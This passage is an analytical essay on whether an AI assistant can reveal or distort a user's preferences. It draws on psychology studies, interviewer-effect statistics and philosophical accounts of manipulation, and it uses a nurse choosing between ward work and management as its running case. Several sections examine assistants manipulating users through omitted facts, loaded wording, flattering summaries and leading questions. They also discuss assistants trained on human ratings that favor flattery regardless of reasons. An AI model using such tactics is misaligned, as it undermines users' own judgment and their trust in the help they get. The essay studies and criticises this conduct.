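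People's actual choices can also be a poor guide to their values. One standard way to infer how much people value staying alive is to look at the extra pay in dangerous jobs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 workers each accept an additional 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death for $1,000 more a year. Together they receive an extra $10 million a year, and on average one of them dies from the added risk, so an economist might conclude that they value a life at $10 million. But Abdel Haq and colleagues point out that dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in other ways, that the people who take them are not typical, and that people are bad at judging small risks. Someone who thinks life is priceless may also forget to fasten a seatbelt. Abdel Haq and colleagues conclude that revealed preferences are not automatically better than stated ones, and their own study asks people which of two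 completed life stories they would prefer for themselves.

### Reading a preference off past behavior

People also learn about themselves from their behavior. *Self-Knowledge* (Wilson and Dunn, 2004) discusses the psychologist Daryl Bem's theory that when our feelings are weak or unclear, we infer them from what we do and the circumstances in which we do it. Someone who has just taken a fourth helping of clam dip may conclude that she loves it. That could be what Wilson calls self-revelation, if she had liked it all along without noticing, or self-fabrication, if she was eating it only because her grandmother kept offering it.

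Most of the experiments show fabrication, partly because fabrication is easier to produce in a laboratory. In one, experimenters pressured people into collecting signatures against air pollution, and they inferred that they must feel strongly about the issue. In another, men looked at pictures of women while listening to a recording that they believed was their own heartbeat, and they decided that they especially liked the pictures during which it sped up.

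An assistant that tells the nurse, "You've swapped out of eleven administrative shifts," is in a similar position to the experimenter with the recording. Even if the number is right, the assistant has chosen which of her actions to mention, and she may have swapped those shifts to work with a friend. Before the assistant or the nurse concludes that she prefers working with patients, they should ask what else could explain the swaps.

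### Reasons that don't carry over into action

The most direct evidence that putting a preference into words can weaken its link to behavior comes from the research group behind the jam and poster studies. In experiments published in 1984 and 1986, the group asked some people to analyze why they felt as they did about something, then compared the feelings people expressed with their later behavior. Wilson and Dunn report that the correlation was lower among those who had analyzed their reasons. According to a research grant summary on Grantome, this may be because people who analyze their reasons report an attitude based on the thoughts and beliefs that come to mind, while their behavior continues to follow their feelings.

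Wilson and colleagues found the weak link between words and behavior when people acted after having had a chance to reevaluate. An immediate choice can still match the words, as it did when the students in the poster study took home posters they had just rated highly. If the nurse emailed the hospital as soon as the conversation ended, her action would match her words whether or not the conversation had distorted them.

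The finding also has limits. In another experiment by the group, analyzing reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics but not of people who knew a lot, whose reasons mostly supported the same view. The nurse knows ward work thoroughly and management hardly at all, so her reasons for and against management are probably less reliable than her reasons about ward work. Glasman and Albarracín also describe research in which thinking about reasons and facts strengthened the link between attitude and behavior for practical activities, such as studying for a test, and weakened it for things people do for enjoyment. Choosing a job is partly a practical matter and partly a question of enjoyment, so both effects may apply.

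Their own meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) raises a different problem for the test. It combined 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants, who formed attitudes toward things that were new to them. Attitudes predicted behavior better when people had direct experience of the thing, had reported their attitude often, or had heard or thought about only one side of the case. An assistant that kept asking the nurse to repeat her view and mentioned only the advantages of the ward might therefore produce a statement that predicted her behavior better than a balanced conversation would, and so pass the test by methods that helped her less.

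### When the question changes the act

Asking people whether they will do something can make them more likely to do it, which psychologists call the question-behavior effect. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which asking students about their intentions to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. If the assistant asks the nurse whether she will apply for ward jobs and she then does, the question may have helped produce the agreement.

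Researchers disagree about how large the effect is. Wood and colleagues combined 116 published tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. Their estimate fell to 0.15 after correcting for disappointing results that seemed to have gone unpublished. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, looked only at randomized trials on health and found an effect of 0.06. The effect disappeared in the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance.

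To see what these figures mean, suppose that half of people would have done the thing anyway. A common conversion gives the share who do it after an effect of size $d$ as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.81d}}$$

| Estimate | Effect ($d$) | Number who act, out of 100 (50 if nobody asks) |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues, all tests | 0.24 | 61 |
| Wood and colleagues, corrected for missing studies | 0.15 | 57 |
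| Miles and colleagues, 43 health trials | 0.06 | 53 |
| Miles and colleagues, six preregistered trials | −0.02 | 49 |

The two reviews covered different behavior, so they may disagree partly about where the effect occurs. Wood and colleagues found larger effects in laboratories than in the field, and larger effects among students than among other people. Two-thirds of the participants in the six preregistered trials came from a single trial on screening for colorectal cancer. Miles and colleagues still think the effect is real, though small and inconsistent, because it also appeared in the 22 trials with the lowest risk of bias (0.07). But researchers had the least freedom to pick a favorable result in the preregistered trials, so it seems safest to assume that asking a single question usually changes behavior very little.

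A single question therefore probably can't explain why a nurse takes a ward job. An assistant that stores her answer, reminds her of it and suggests ward-based courses does much more than ask once, and these trials don't show how much that would affect her choice. Wood and colleagues also found larger effects for socially desirable behavior. If that holds for careers, asking about patient care would affect the nurse's choice more than asking about pay.

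It is also hard to observe behavior without influencing it. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* cites evidence that people who wear pedometers walk more, particularly if they can read the step count. They may be responding to the number or to the thought that a researcher will see it, and *Isolating the role of researcher observation on reactivity to the measurement of physical activity* notes that most studies cannot separate the two. Similarly, if the nurse knows that the assistant can see which job advertisements she opens, that knowledge may affect which ones she chooses.

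### Words meant to change the habit

A more basic objection to the test is that people often put a value into words because they are not living up to it. For example, a woman who has smoked a pack a day for twenty years might tell an assistant that she wants to quit, then light a cigarette alone on her balcony an hour later. Her statement conflicts with her past choices, her later choice and what she does when nobody is asking. That conflict doesn't show that the conversation distorted her preference or that she really wants to go on smoking. She was stating an aim, which she would have had no need to do if her behavior already matched it.

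Defenders of revealed preference might answer that she wants to quit but wants the cigarette more. That may describe what happened on the balcony, but it doesn't settle what a helper should do for her. It also treats the strength of an urge as a measure of how much she values giving in to it, which is what she disputes. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* cites research in which attitudes predicted behavior less well when people's thoughts and feelings about something conflicted. A mismatch like hers may therefore reflect real conflict, which researchers can try to measure, rather than insincerity. Just asking her about smoking probably won't resolve it, since Wood and colleagues found no reliable effect of asking in 18 tests on risky or undesirable behavior.

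Behavior is also a poor guide to people's values when they have few options. *The effect of counterfactual treatment on the consistency between ethnic minority values and value-expressive behavioral intentions* lists financial and institutional constraints among the things that keep people from acting on their values. A hospital cleaner who has worked nights for ten years may hate them but need the extra pay for rent. A woman may stay with a violent husband because she is afraid of what he would do if she left. If either of them says, "I want out," an assistant that trusted their past behavior over their words would mistake the effects of poverty or fear for a preference.

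In these two cases people keep the wish despite the constraint, but sometimes they lose it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that has unintentionally adjusted to what is available. He distinguishes it from deliberately learning to be content with what one can have. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in India who had put up with violence at home or lower pay than men without thinking of this as a violation of their rights.

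An adaptive preference can easily pass the test. If the cleaner has persuaded herself that nights suit her, she will say so and turn up every night. Elster suggests looking at whether the person was free to do otherwise, because if she was, necessity can't explain her wish. An assistant could ask the cleaner which shift she would choose if days paid the same. Her answer would still be something she says rather than does, and years of making the best of nights might influence it, but it would at least separate her view of the shift from the pay. The question would also allow for the possibility that she likes nights, which an assistant shouldn't rule out just because she is poor.

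### Weighing a mismatch

A reasonable reply to these cases is to treat behavior as evidence about a preference without making it the authority. How strong the evidence is depends on how much more likely the person would be to act that way if she had the preference than if she didn't:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{P(\text{act} \mid \text{has the preference})}{P(\text{act} \mid \text{does not})}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of nurses who most want to be with patients would turn down a desk job, compared with 20% of other nurses. Turning one down is then evidence, by four to one, that a nurse most wants to be with patients. If 95% of cleaners who like working nights would stay on them, but so would 90% of those who hate them and need the money, then working nights for ten years is almost no evidence of liking them. The smoker's cigarette is similarly weak evidence that she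 doesn't want to quit, because most people who want to quit also smoke on a given evening. Paying for nicotine patches would be strong evidence that she does want to quit, as she says, because few contented smokers buy them.

When what a person says she prefers doesn't match what she does, the mismatch should count against her statement if she repeatedly passed up a real alternative that she knew about and could afford, and has done nothing one would expect from someone with that preference. It should count more heavily if the statement was flattering or came just after she had explained herself to a helper. The mismatch should count against the habit when addiction, fear or lack of money would have led her to act the same way whatever she preferred, and when she has made sacrifices to try to change it, especially if she began before anyone asked.

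Suppose instead that the nurse had volunteered for administrative shifts for years. The assistant should show her the mismatch and ask about it before deciding whether to believe her words or her record. She might say that she hadn't noticed and that she evidently likes running things, which would correct the sentence. Or she might say that her mother was ill and she needed regular hours. The choice-blindness experiments showed that people can find a reason for almost anything, but this one can be checked against the rota. If she went back to the ward when her mother recovered, the administrative shifts are weak evidence against her wish to be with patients.

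## Influence that bypasses reasoning

The rota can show that the nurse went back to the ward when her mother recovered, but not how she arrived at the sentence she now defends. Under another test, a change of preference is illegitimate if it bypassed the person's capacity to weigh reasons.

The extreme case is an imaginary subliminal message that makes people buy Coke by flashing "Drink Coke" too briefly for them to notice. It would work whatever they thought of the drink, so their purchases would not show what they cared about. (Real subliminal advertising almost certainly works much less well than this.) But someone who weighs a consideration can reject it. If the assistant points out that the management post includes two days a week on the ward, the nurse can check the claim, decide that it matters little, and carry on as before. She has no such chance to reject an influence that bypasses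 her judgment, so the resulting preference depends on what the helper did and not on what she cares about.

Philosophers have worked out this idea mostly in debates about manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) begins with Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons and turns to other tactics. He might exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgment. All of these could reasonably count as manipulation, but none avoids Tonya's thinking entirely, as the subliminal message would. When Irving nags her, for example, she thinks about the nagging and gives in. Taken literally, "bypass" therefore excludes most ordinary manipulation.

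### Gorin's cases

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, considers looser readings of the claim that manipulators always threaten people's rational capacities, and offers a counterexample to each. These capacities are the abilities to revise beliefs logically, judge options by one's own beliefs and values, adjust those beliefs and values after learning something new, and act on one's conclusions.

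On the strictest reading, manipulation doesn't engage these capacities at all, as when the brainwashers gave Beth her new values. In Gorin's case Election, a presidential candidate named Jones is very skeptical about God but quotes Scripture to attract religious conservatives. If they vote for him because of it, he has plausibly manipulated them. But the tactic depends on their reasoning, since they have to infer that he is like them and count that in his favor. A defender of the view can reply that manipulation subverts reasoning even when it doesn't bypass it. Jones's voters did reason, but they would probably have voted differently if they had known more about him.

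Subverting someone's reasoning might mean actively interfering with it, by producing a state of mind that stops it from working properly. Officials do this when they frighten the public before proposing a security law. Gorin offers Futile Treatment as a counterexample to this reading. Ms. Jackson is ninety, has at most six months to live, and insists on an expensive treatment for a less serious illness. Her doctor has already decided not to provide it but wants to spare her feelings. Instead of telling her that 90% of patients survive the treatment, he says, equally truthfully, that 10% do not, and she turns it down. The doctor used an existing weakness, people's tendency to react differently to the same figure in a different form, without creating panic or compulsion in her. The defender can reply that a process subverts reasoning whenever it keeps reasoning from performing its function,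 which is to help the person achieve her own ends. Ms. Jackson wanted every chance of better health, and the wording led her to refuse one.

Lucrative Suicide is a counterexample to that version. After long reflection, Jacques has concluded that life without God would be meaningless and not worth continuing, but he believes in God. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them in the hope that Jacques will kill himself. Jacques thinks them over and does so. James has manipulated him, even though every step followed from Jacques's own beliefs and values. The defender's last option is to say that the purpose of reasoning is to respond to the reasons there really are, including reasons the person doesn't recognize. On that view, Jacques's reasoning failed because he was wrong to think he had reason to die, and James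 exploited the mistake.

Gorin answers this widest version with two examples of manipulators who use good reasons. In Trust Me, someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months, and until then he gives you sensible advice and true information so that you will believe the lie. He never tells it because he has to leave the country. You did well to follow his advice, but if you later read about his plan in his journal, you could reasonably say that he had been manipulating you. In Global Warming, a candidate argues persuasively for popular policies only so that she can win office and cut emissions, which most of her voters oppose. Gorin concludes that one person can manipulate another using only good reasons and sound arguments.

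One could call the advice in Trust Me preparation for a lie rather than manipulation. Massimo Renzo, whose 2025 account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, gives a more interesting defense of the link between manipulation and reason. He agrees that manipulators use people's reasoning instead of bypassing it. In his view, they use it to keep people from responding properly to their reasons, so that people do either the wrong thing or the right thing for the wrong reason. This covers Election, because a candidate's faked piety is a bad reason to vote for even the best candidate. It is harder to see how it covers Trust Me, where the advice was good and you followed it because it was good.

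Trust Me also distinguishes whether the nurse's helper treated her badly from whether her new preference is really hers. Suppose an assistant gives her accurate, relevant facts about both jobs only because its developer wants her to renew her subscription. She might have a complaint against the developer, but if she weighed the facts herself, the change in her preference is still a clarification. The motive matters mainly as a warning that the assistant will give her bad reasons when those would do more to keep her subscribed.

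### Hiding, tricking, pressing and not caring

Other philosophers have tried to define manipulation without appealing to bypassing. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which affects people in a way they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits Ms. Jackson's case, because she had no idea that the form of the figure had moved her.

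Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects to the hidden-influence account of manipulation on the grounds that some manipulation is open. A father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she eventually cancels the trip. A marketing expert who hadn't planned to have children sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows why she is seeing them but starts to doubt her decision anyway. Defenders of the hidden-influence account reply that if people can see an influence but can't resist it, it is coercion, and if they can resist it but give in, they have simply acted on a bad reason.

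Klenk also finds it odd that, on this account, a car salesman who plays on a customer's pride would stop manipulating her once she noticed. That does seem wrong as a judgment of the salesman, whose behavior hasn't changed. It is more plausible as a judgment of the customer's preference, because once she notices the appeal to her pride she has a chance to discount it, although noticing an influence doesn't always stop it.

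Robert Noggle's 1996 account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. In Noggle's view, beliefs ought to be true, attention ought to go to what is most relevant, and emotions ought to fit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of such ideals. The ideals are the manipulator's own, so someone who sincerely passes on a false belief isn't manipulating anyone. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* offers the counterexample of a husband who tells his wife, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." He doesn't seem to be trying to give her a false belief or an unfitting emotion.

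The husband is applying pressure, which some philosophers treat as a distinct form of manipulation. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who isn't convinced he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. He could refuse, so the doctor hasn't coerced him, but refusing would be awkward. Most of these philosophers say only that some manipulation consists of pressure, which leaves open what pressure and trickery have in common. In a 2025 book, Noggle proposes that both work by getting people to make a mistake. With pressure, the mistake is giving in against their better judgment.

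Klenk's own proposal is that manipulation is careless influence. In Klenk's definition, an influencer $M$ aims to manipulate a person $S$ if and only if

- $M$ aims for $S$ to do, think or feel $b$ through some method $m$, and
- $M$ disregards whether $m$ reveals to $S$ whatever reasons $S$ may have for $b$.

In the later version of the account, the second condition depends on what the influencer would do on finding that a method didn't show people their reasons. A persuader would choose a different method, whereas a manipulator would keep using the same one as long as it worked. The persuader doesn't have to care about the other person's goals. A marketer whose poster lists a medicine's real benefits isn't manipulating anyone, even if he is indifferent to the people who read it. Much ordinary selling does count as manipulation on this account, as does much of what parents do with small children.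 Klenk accepts this and adds that manipulation is not always wrong.

### Four things an assistant might do

Suppose that while helping the nurse, the assistant does the following:

- It mentions the patients she would miss but not the two days a week on the ward that come with the management post.
- She talks about "moving on from" bedside work, and it writes "walking away from" bedside work.
- It sums her up with the words "You're someone who puts people before money."
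- It asks, "Isn't being with patients why you became a nurse?"

The nurse reads all of this and thinks about it, so strictly speaking, nothing bypasses her reasoning. The other accounts disagree more. The table leaves out, for now, whether the assistant intended anything.

| | Does it subvert her reasoning? | Is it hidden? | Does it have the effect of a trick? | Does it put pressure on her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
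| Omitted fact | Yes, if the fact would have mattered to her | Yes, because she can't see what is missing | Yes, because it keeps her attention off something relevant | No |
| Loaded synonym | Yes, if the word moved her and the job didn't | Partly, though she could compare it with her own words | Yes, if it makes her feel guilt that doesn't fit the facts | A little |
| Flattering summary | Yes, if she chose so as to live up to it | She can see the compliment but perhaps not its effect | Yes, if it is untrue or makes pride seem relevant | Yes, because disagreeing means turning down praise |
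| Leading question | Yes, if it stops her from considering other reasons | No | Yes, if she became a nurse for some other reason | Yes, because "no" is the awkward answer |

On the carelessness account, the verdict in all four cases depends on why the assistant chose those words. It might have asked the leading question because the nurse had mentioned her reasons for going into nursing and then seemed to forget them, or because questions like that tend to get agreement.

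Omissions are the hardest to judge, because every helper leaves things out. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) describes Anna, who is arguing to Bob for a strongly pro-choice view of abortion. She knows facts about fetal development that would make Bob hesitate, but she withholds them because she thinks they would mislead him. Everything she says may be true and well argued, but she has controlled which facts Bob can reason with. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and thinks it usually wrongs Bob, because he hasn't agreed to it and it would stop working if he knew. Leaving facts out isn't rational manipulation if Anna merely runs out of time, if she isn't trying to persuade Bob, or if he has good reason to expect a one-sided case, as he would from a salesperson.

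By these conditions, an assistant that leaves out the hospital's parking arrangements to keep its answer short is not manipulating the nurse. It is manipulating her if it has concluded that the ward would suit her best and omits the two days in case they tempt her, even if it believes this is for her own good. She would hardly expect a one-sided case from a system that offered to help her work out what she wants. Breakey also notes that lack of time is a weaker excuse in a long conversation, and twenty minutes gives the assistant enough time to mention the two days a week.

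Often, though, nobody has decided to leave anything out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different notifications and layouts and keeps those that increase a target behavior, such as time spent on a platform. It could easily end up with influences we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers insist that manipulation requires intent, so on their view the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone. Others say that it manipulates in a looser sense, or that it is manipulative because its designer didn't take enough care.

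Training on human ratings can put an assistant in a similar position. If people rate flattering summaries highly, training will favor such summaries whether or not they show anyone a reason, which is close to what Klenk means by carelessness. In 2021 Klenk suggested that machines might be unable to avoid this carelessness, since most of them could not understand causes, let alone what makes something a reason. That argument is weaker now that assistants can explain in detail which facts bear on a choice and why. But an assistant might be able to explain that a compliment is no reason to take a job and still offer the compliment because compliments earned high ratings in training.

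We may be able to judge the nurse's preference without settling whether the assistant manipulated her. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* describes a related dispute about why people seem less responsible for what they do as a result of manipulation. One view is that they seem less responsible because someone manipulated them. The other is that they seem less responsible because they acquired the relevant attitudes in a way that bypassed their control over their own minds. Philosophers compare the two views by imagining that a natural force produces exactly the same change in someone. Xiaofei Liu argues that such cases favor the first view.

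That dispute is about responsibility, but the assistant has to decide whether to act on what the nurse says she wants. If the phrase "walking away from" tipped her decision, her answer is a poor guide to what she cares about, and it is equally poor whether the assistant chose the phrase to sway her or produced it by chance. So distortion can occur without manipulation, and Trust Me suggests that the reverse is also possible.

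### If every wording frames

A defender of the assistant could object that it had to word the question somehow. A surgeon must give either the survival rate or the death rate, or put one before the other, and a cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level. The experiments on bets and road safety also suggested that there may be no neutral way to ask the nurse about pay and patients. If all wording frames the choice, the defender could argue, then framing can't be wrong in itself, and choosing a frame deliberately is no worse than using one by accident.

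People can't escape all nonrational influence, but the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that this doesn't entitle anyone to use it on them deliberately. It gives the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and will inevitably bump into other passengers. Jones deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. The fact that some bumping was unavoidable doesn't excuse this bump.

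The reply shows that the unavoidability of framing doesn't excuse every choice of frame, but it doesn't show that all deliberate framing is wrong. A passenger who is about to be thrown against someone can reasonably try to fall toward the person holding the rail. A surgeon can present information in the order that patients find easiest to understand. Jones acted wrongly because he used the crush for a purpose of his own that his rival would have rejected. A developer who discovers that a phrase pushes users toward one answer, and keeps the phrase because users rate it highly, is in much the same position as Jones.

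An assistant that slants a question by accident is less to blame than one that does it on purpose, but the answer it gets can be just as unreliable. The assistant should still ask the person in more than one way, and if their answer reverses when the wording changes, it shouldn't just pick the one it likes better.

### Feelings that reveal a reason

A lot of influence that isn't rational argument seems harmless or even helpful, though the test has so far treated it as suspect. A smoker may learn nothing new from graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs, and people who appeal to the Golden Rule ask others to imagine how an action would feel from the other side. Few people would call either manipulative in general. *Manipulation* (Todd, 2013) gives the example of a man who wears cologne on a date. He hopes his date will feel attracted to him without thinking about why, but most people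 wouldn't say he is manipulating anyone.

Todd suggests two explanations. Wearing cologne doesn't rely on special knowledge of the other person, and everybody knows that people do it on dates. Neither explanation applies well to the nurse's case, because an assistant with a stored profile does have special knowledge of her, and people have had much less time to learn what to expect from assistants than from dates.

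Suppose the nurse reads a novel about a ward sister who takes a desk job, and cries when the woman walks past her old ward. The novel hasn't given her an argument, but it may have shown her what it would be like to lose bedside work, which she hadn't imagined while comparing salaries. In Klenk's terms, an influence reveals reasons if it makes a person more likely to act on the reasons she has because she recognizes them, and feelings can do this as well as arguments can. If the novel did this for the nurse, it clarified her preference.

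The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that once some appeals to emotion count as reasoning, we need to know which ones, and the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to tell us that. Gorin's later suggestion that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons gives a partial answer. If we leave out "deliberately," we can ask whether the influence would have moved the nurse just as much if the facts had been different. The flattering summary does badly on this test, because "You're someone who steps up to lead" could have pushed her toward management just as easily whatever the facts were. The novel does better if the post really would cut her off from patients. But if its heroine never sees a patient again, while the nurse would have two days a week on the ward, the scene moved her by showing her a different job from the one she would have.

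Bypassing someone's reasoning for her own good may sometimes be acceptable. Gorin describes a severely depressed patient whose illness makes it hard for her to choose in line with her considered judgment, so her doctor frames a decision to lead her to the choice that fits it. Gorin regards this as manipulation but not as wrong, because the framing stands in for reasoning that isn't working properly. But the doctor already knows the patient's considered judgment, while an assistant helping someone find out what she wants usually doesn't, so it can't justify bypassing her reasoning on the grounds that the resulting choice will match that judgment.

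A change of preference that comes through reasoning isn't always a clarification either. The students who gave reasons in the poster study were weighing considerations, and nobody misled them, but they ended up less satisfied. A test that accepted only changes a person had argued herself into would favor whatever is easiest to put into words. It seems better to require that she be able to find out what moved her and set it aside if it has no bearing on the choice. The nurse's sinking feeling at the thought of the management post can meet that requirement, because if she traces it to the assistant's phrase "endless budget meetings," she can ask the hospital how many meetings there are.

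## Whether a different helper would have drawn out the same preference

The nurse could trace her sinking feeling to "endless budget meetings" because she remembered the phrase. A slight lean running through twenty minutes of questions is much harder to spot. But if such a lean produced her preference, a helper without it would probably have led her to a different one. Her preference would then fail the test of helper-independence, which can be run in four ways:

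1. **No helper.** The nurse writes down what she wants before she discusses it with anyone.
2. **A different helper.** She talks the choice over again with someone else, such as a colleague or a career adviser.
3. **A helper with the opposite leaning.** She talks to someone who would like her to take the management post, such as a friend who loves running a ward.
4. **Restating and applying.** Some weeks later she puts the value into her own words, without looking at the assistant's sentence, and applies it to a case that nobody has discussed with her.

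She would have to write her answer alone before the conversation, because afterward she would partly be remembering it. Even then, the answer she writes alone may be worse than the one she reaches with help. Carmita Wood, for example, had no helper when she wrote "personal" reasons on her benefits form.

The friend who loves management provides a harder test. If the nurse still wants the ward after hearing the best honest case against it, the assistant's leaning probably doesn't explain her preference. If she changes her mind, we learn less, because a persuasive friend can talk people out of things they care about.

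For the last test, suppose someone offers her a job visiting patients at home, with an hour alone with each and a lot of driving. If "I want to stay close to patients" describes something she cares about, she should be able to say whether this job offers more of it than the ward does. If she only liked the sentence, she will have little except its wording to judge by. The test shows whether she has made the value her own, but not where she got it, since Beth could also have applied the values that the brainwashers gave her to new cases.

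### Measuring the helper's share

Nobody can send the nurse back to the morning before her conversation and give her a different helper. Researchers can, however, measure how much helpers matter across a group of people. Suppose people talk to a helper and then rate their preference from 0 (certainly management) to 10 (certainly the ward). The score of person $p$ after talking to helper $h$ is

$$y_{ph} = \mu + a_p + b_h + c_{ph} + e_{ph}$$

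Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $a_p$ is how far this person differs from it. The helper's general lean, $b_h$, moves everyone the same way, while $c_{ph}$ is the extra effect of this helper on this person. Chance, such as a bad mood or a misread question, is $e_{ph}$. If the terms are independent, their variances add up, and the share due to the helper is

$$H = \frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_c^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

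The closer $H$ is to zero, the more helper-independent the preferences are. Here are invented scores for four nurses who each talked to three helpers. In the first table, the helper hardly matters:

| | Helper 1 | Helper 2 | Helper 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A | 9 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Nurse B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Nurse C | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Nurse D | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5 |

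In the second, the helper dominates:

| | Helper 1 | Helper 2 | Helper 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Nurse B | 9 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Nurse C | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Nurse D | 7 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Average | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

We can measure the variation by squaring each score's distance from the overall average of 5 and adding up the squares. The total for the first table is 126. Differences between the nurses' averages account for 3 × (4² + 2² + 2² + 4²) = 120 of this, or 95%. Differences between the helpers' averages account for 4 × (0² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 2, or less than 2%, which leaves 4. The total for the second table is 82, of which the nurses account for 6 (7%) and the helpers for 72 (88%), again leaving 4.

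The leftover part mixes chance with the effect of particular pairings of nurse and helper. Separating them would require each nurse to talk to the same helper more than once. This is worth doing because an assistant that adapts to its users might push them in different directions. Suppose one helper brings Nurse A to 9 and Nurse B to 1, and another does the reverse. Each nurse and each helper then averages 5, so the averages show no difference between nurses or between helpers, even though each nurse's preference depends entirely on which helper she talked to.

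$H$ also depends on how much people differ to begin with, so it helps to report the shift in points as well. If the four nurses in the first table had all averaged 5, the same half-point differences between helpers would have made up a third of the variation. A real study would also need far more than three helpers. *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys* reports that estimates of this kind were unstable even with the 30 to 40 interviewers that most surveys used.

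### What survey interviewers do to answers

Survey researchers have estimated a close relative of $H$ for decades. Beullens and Loosveldt (2016), in *Interviewer Effects in the European Social Survey*, define the interviewer's share of the variation in answers as

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_{\text{int}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{int}}^2 + \sigma_{\varepsilon}^2}$$

Each respondent usually meets only one interviewer, so $\sigma_{\varepsilon}^2$ includes all variation in answers except what comes from the interviewer's general lean. An interviewer who pushed half the respondents one way and half the other would add nothing to $\rho$, so $\rho$ can understate how much people's answers depend on who asked.

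The share is usually small. Beullens and Loosveldt give a typical range of 0 to 0.05, with some values of 0.10 and much higher ones in some European countries. Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects*, report values from 0.001 to 0.20 and above, with medians typically below 0.02. But even a small lean adds up, because an interviewer repeats it with every respondent. If each interviewer questions $b$ people, the variance of the survey's average answer grows by a factor of

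$$1 + (b - 1)\rho$$

If each interviewer conducts 50 interviews and the share is 0.02, the factor is 1.98. A survey of 1,000 people is then about as precise as one of 505 people whose answers no interviewer had influenced. A popular AI assistant talks to millions of people, so even a bias too slight to matter much to any one user could noticeably change what people say they want overall.

Interviewers influence answers to some questions much more than others. Schnell and Kreuter (2005), in *Separating Interviewer and Sampling-Point Effects*, studied a German survey on fear of crime. In each of 160 neighborhoods, separate survey companies sent their own interviewers to randomly chosen households, while other households got the same questionnaire by mail. People in one neighborhood tend to give similar answers because they live in similar circumstances or because the same interviewer questioned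 them. The mail survey shows how similar the answers are without an interviewer, so it serves as a no-helper condition.

This similarity raised the variance of an average answer by roughly 20% in the mail survey and by roughly 90% in the face-to-face surveys. Across 118 items in the face-to-face surveys, interviewers accounted for an average of 77% of the similarity, and neighborhoods for the rest. These are shares of the similarity within neighborhoods, so they are much larger than the interviewer's share of all variation. Interviewers accounted for more of the similarity when items were sensitive (84%, against 69% for other items) or non-factual (83%, against 71% for factual items). Their share was also slightly higher for open questions and difficult ones, but those differences could have been due to chance. Schnell and Kreuter found that the interviewers' share rose from 63% for items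 with none of these four features to 87% for items with three or four.

They suggest that interviewers have more influence when respondents have no firm answer in mind. Even a factual question about the distance to the nearest train station fits this explanation, because few people know the figure. Interviewers accounted for two-thirds of the similarity in the answers to that question. *What Types of Survey Questions are Prone to Interviewer Effects?* (2025), which draws on about 29,000 estimates from 28 European countries, also finds that attitude questions and questions late in the interview are especially vulnerable.

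"What do you want from your work?" has all four features that Schnell and Kreuter counted, and an assistant may ask it late in a long conversation. The typical share of 0.02 is therefore probably too low for the nurse's case. *Be Wary of Those Who Ask* describes an experiment in Uganda that randomly paired interviewers with respondents. The interviewer made very little difference to many answers but accounted for over 30% of the variation in answers about political preferences.

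Improvising doesn't always give a helper more influence than following a script, as most survey interviewers do. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018), in *Can conversational interviewing improve survey response quality without increasing interviewer effects?*, tested a style in which interviewers can explain questions in their own words. It improved the answers and seldom raised by much the share of variation in answers that was due to the interviewer. But explaining what a question means is safer than suggesting possible answers, and an assistant that helps people find their values often does both.

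### When all the helpers are AI systems

The easiest way for the nurse to find a different helper is to open another company's assistant, but comparing assistants can't reveal a bias they all share. Suppose three assistants each add three points to everyone's preference for the ward. The helpers then don't differ, so $H$ is zero and the three points become part of the overall average $\mu$. The nurse may still feel that she has a second opinion if the other assistant also brings her to "I want to stay close to patients."

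Systems that learned from similar text and similar human ratings could easily push people in the same direction. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, all three chatbots shifted people's values toward the personal side. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, 2026) found that three models mostly distorted people's drafts in the same direction. Rahman and colleagues' control group read AI-written text, so their study can't show how people would have answered with a human helper or with none.

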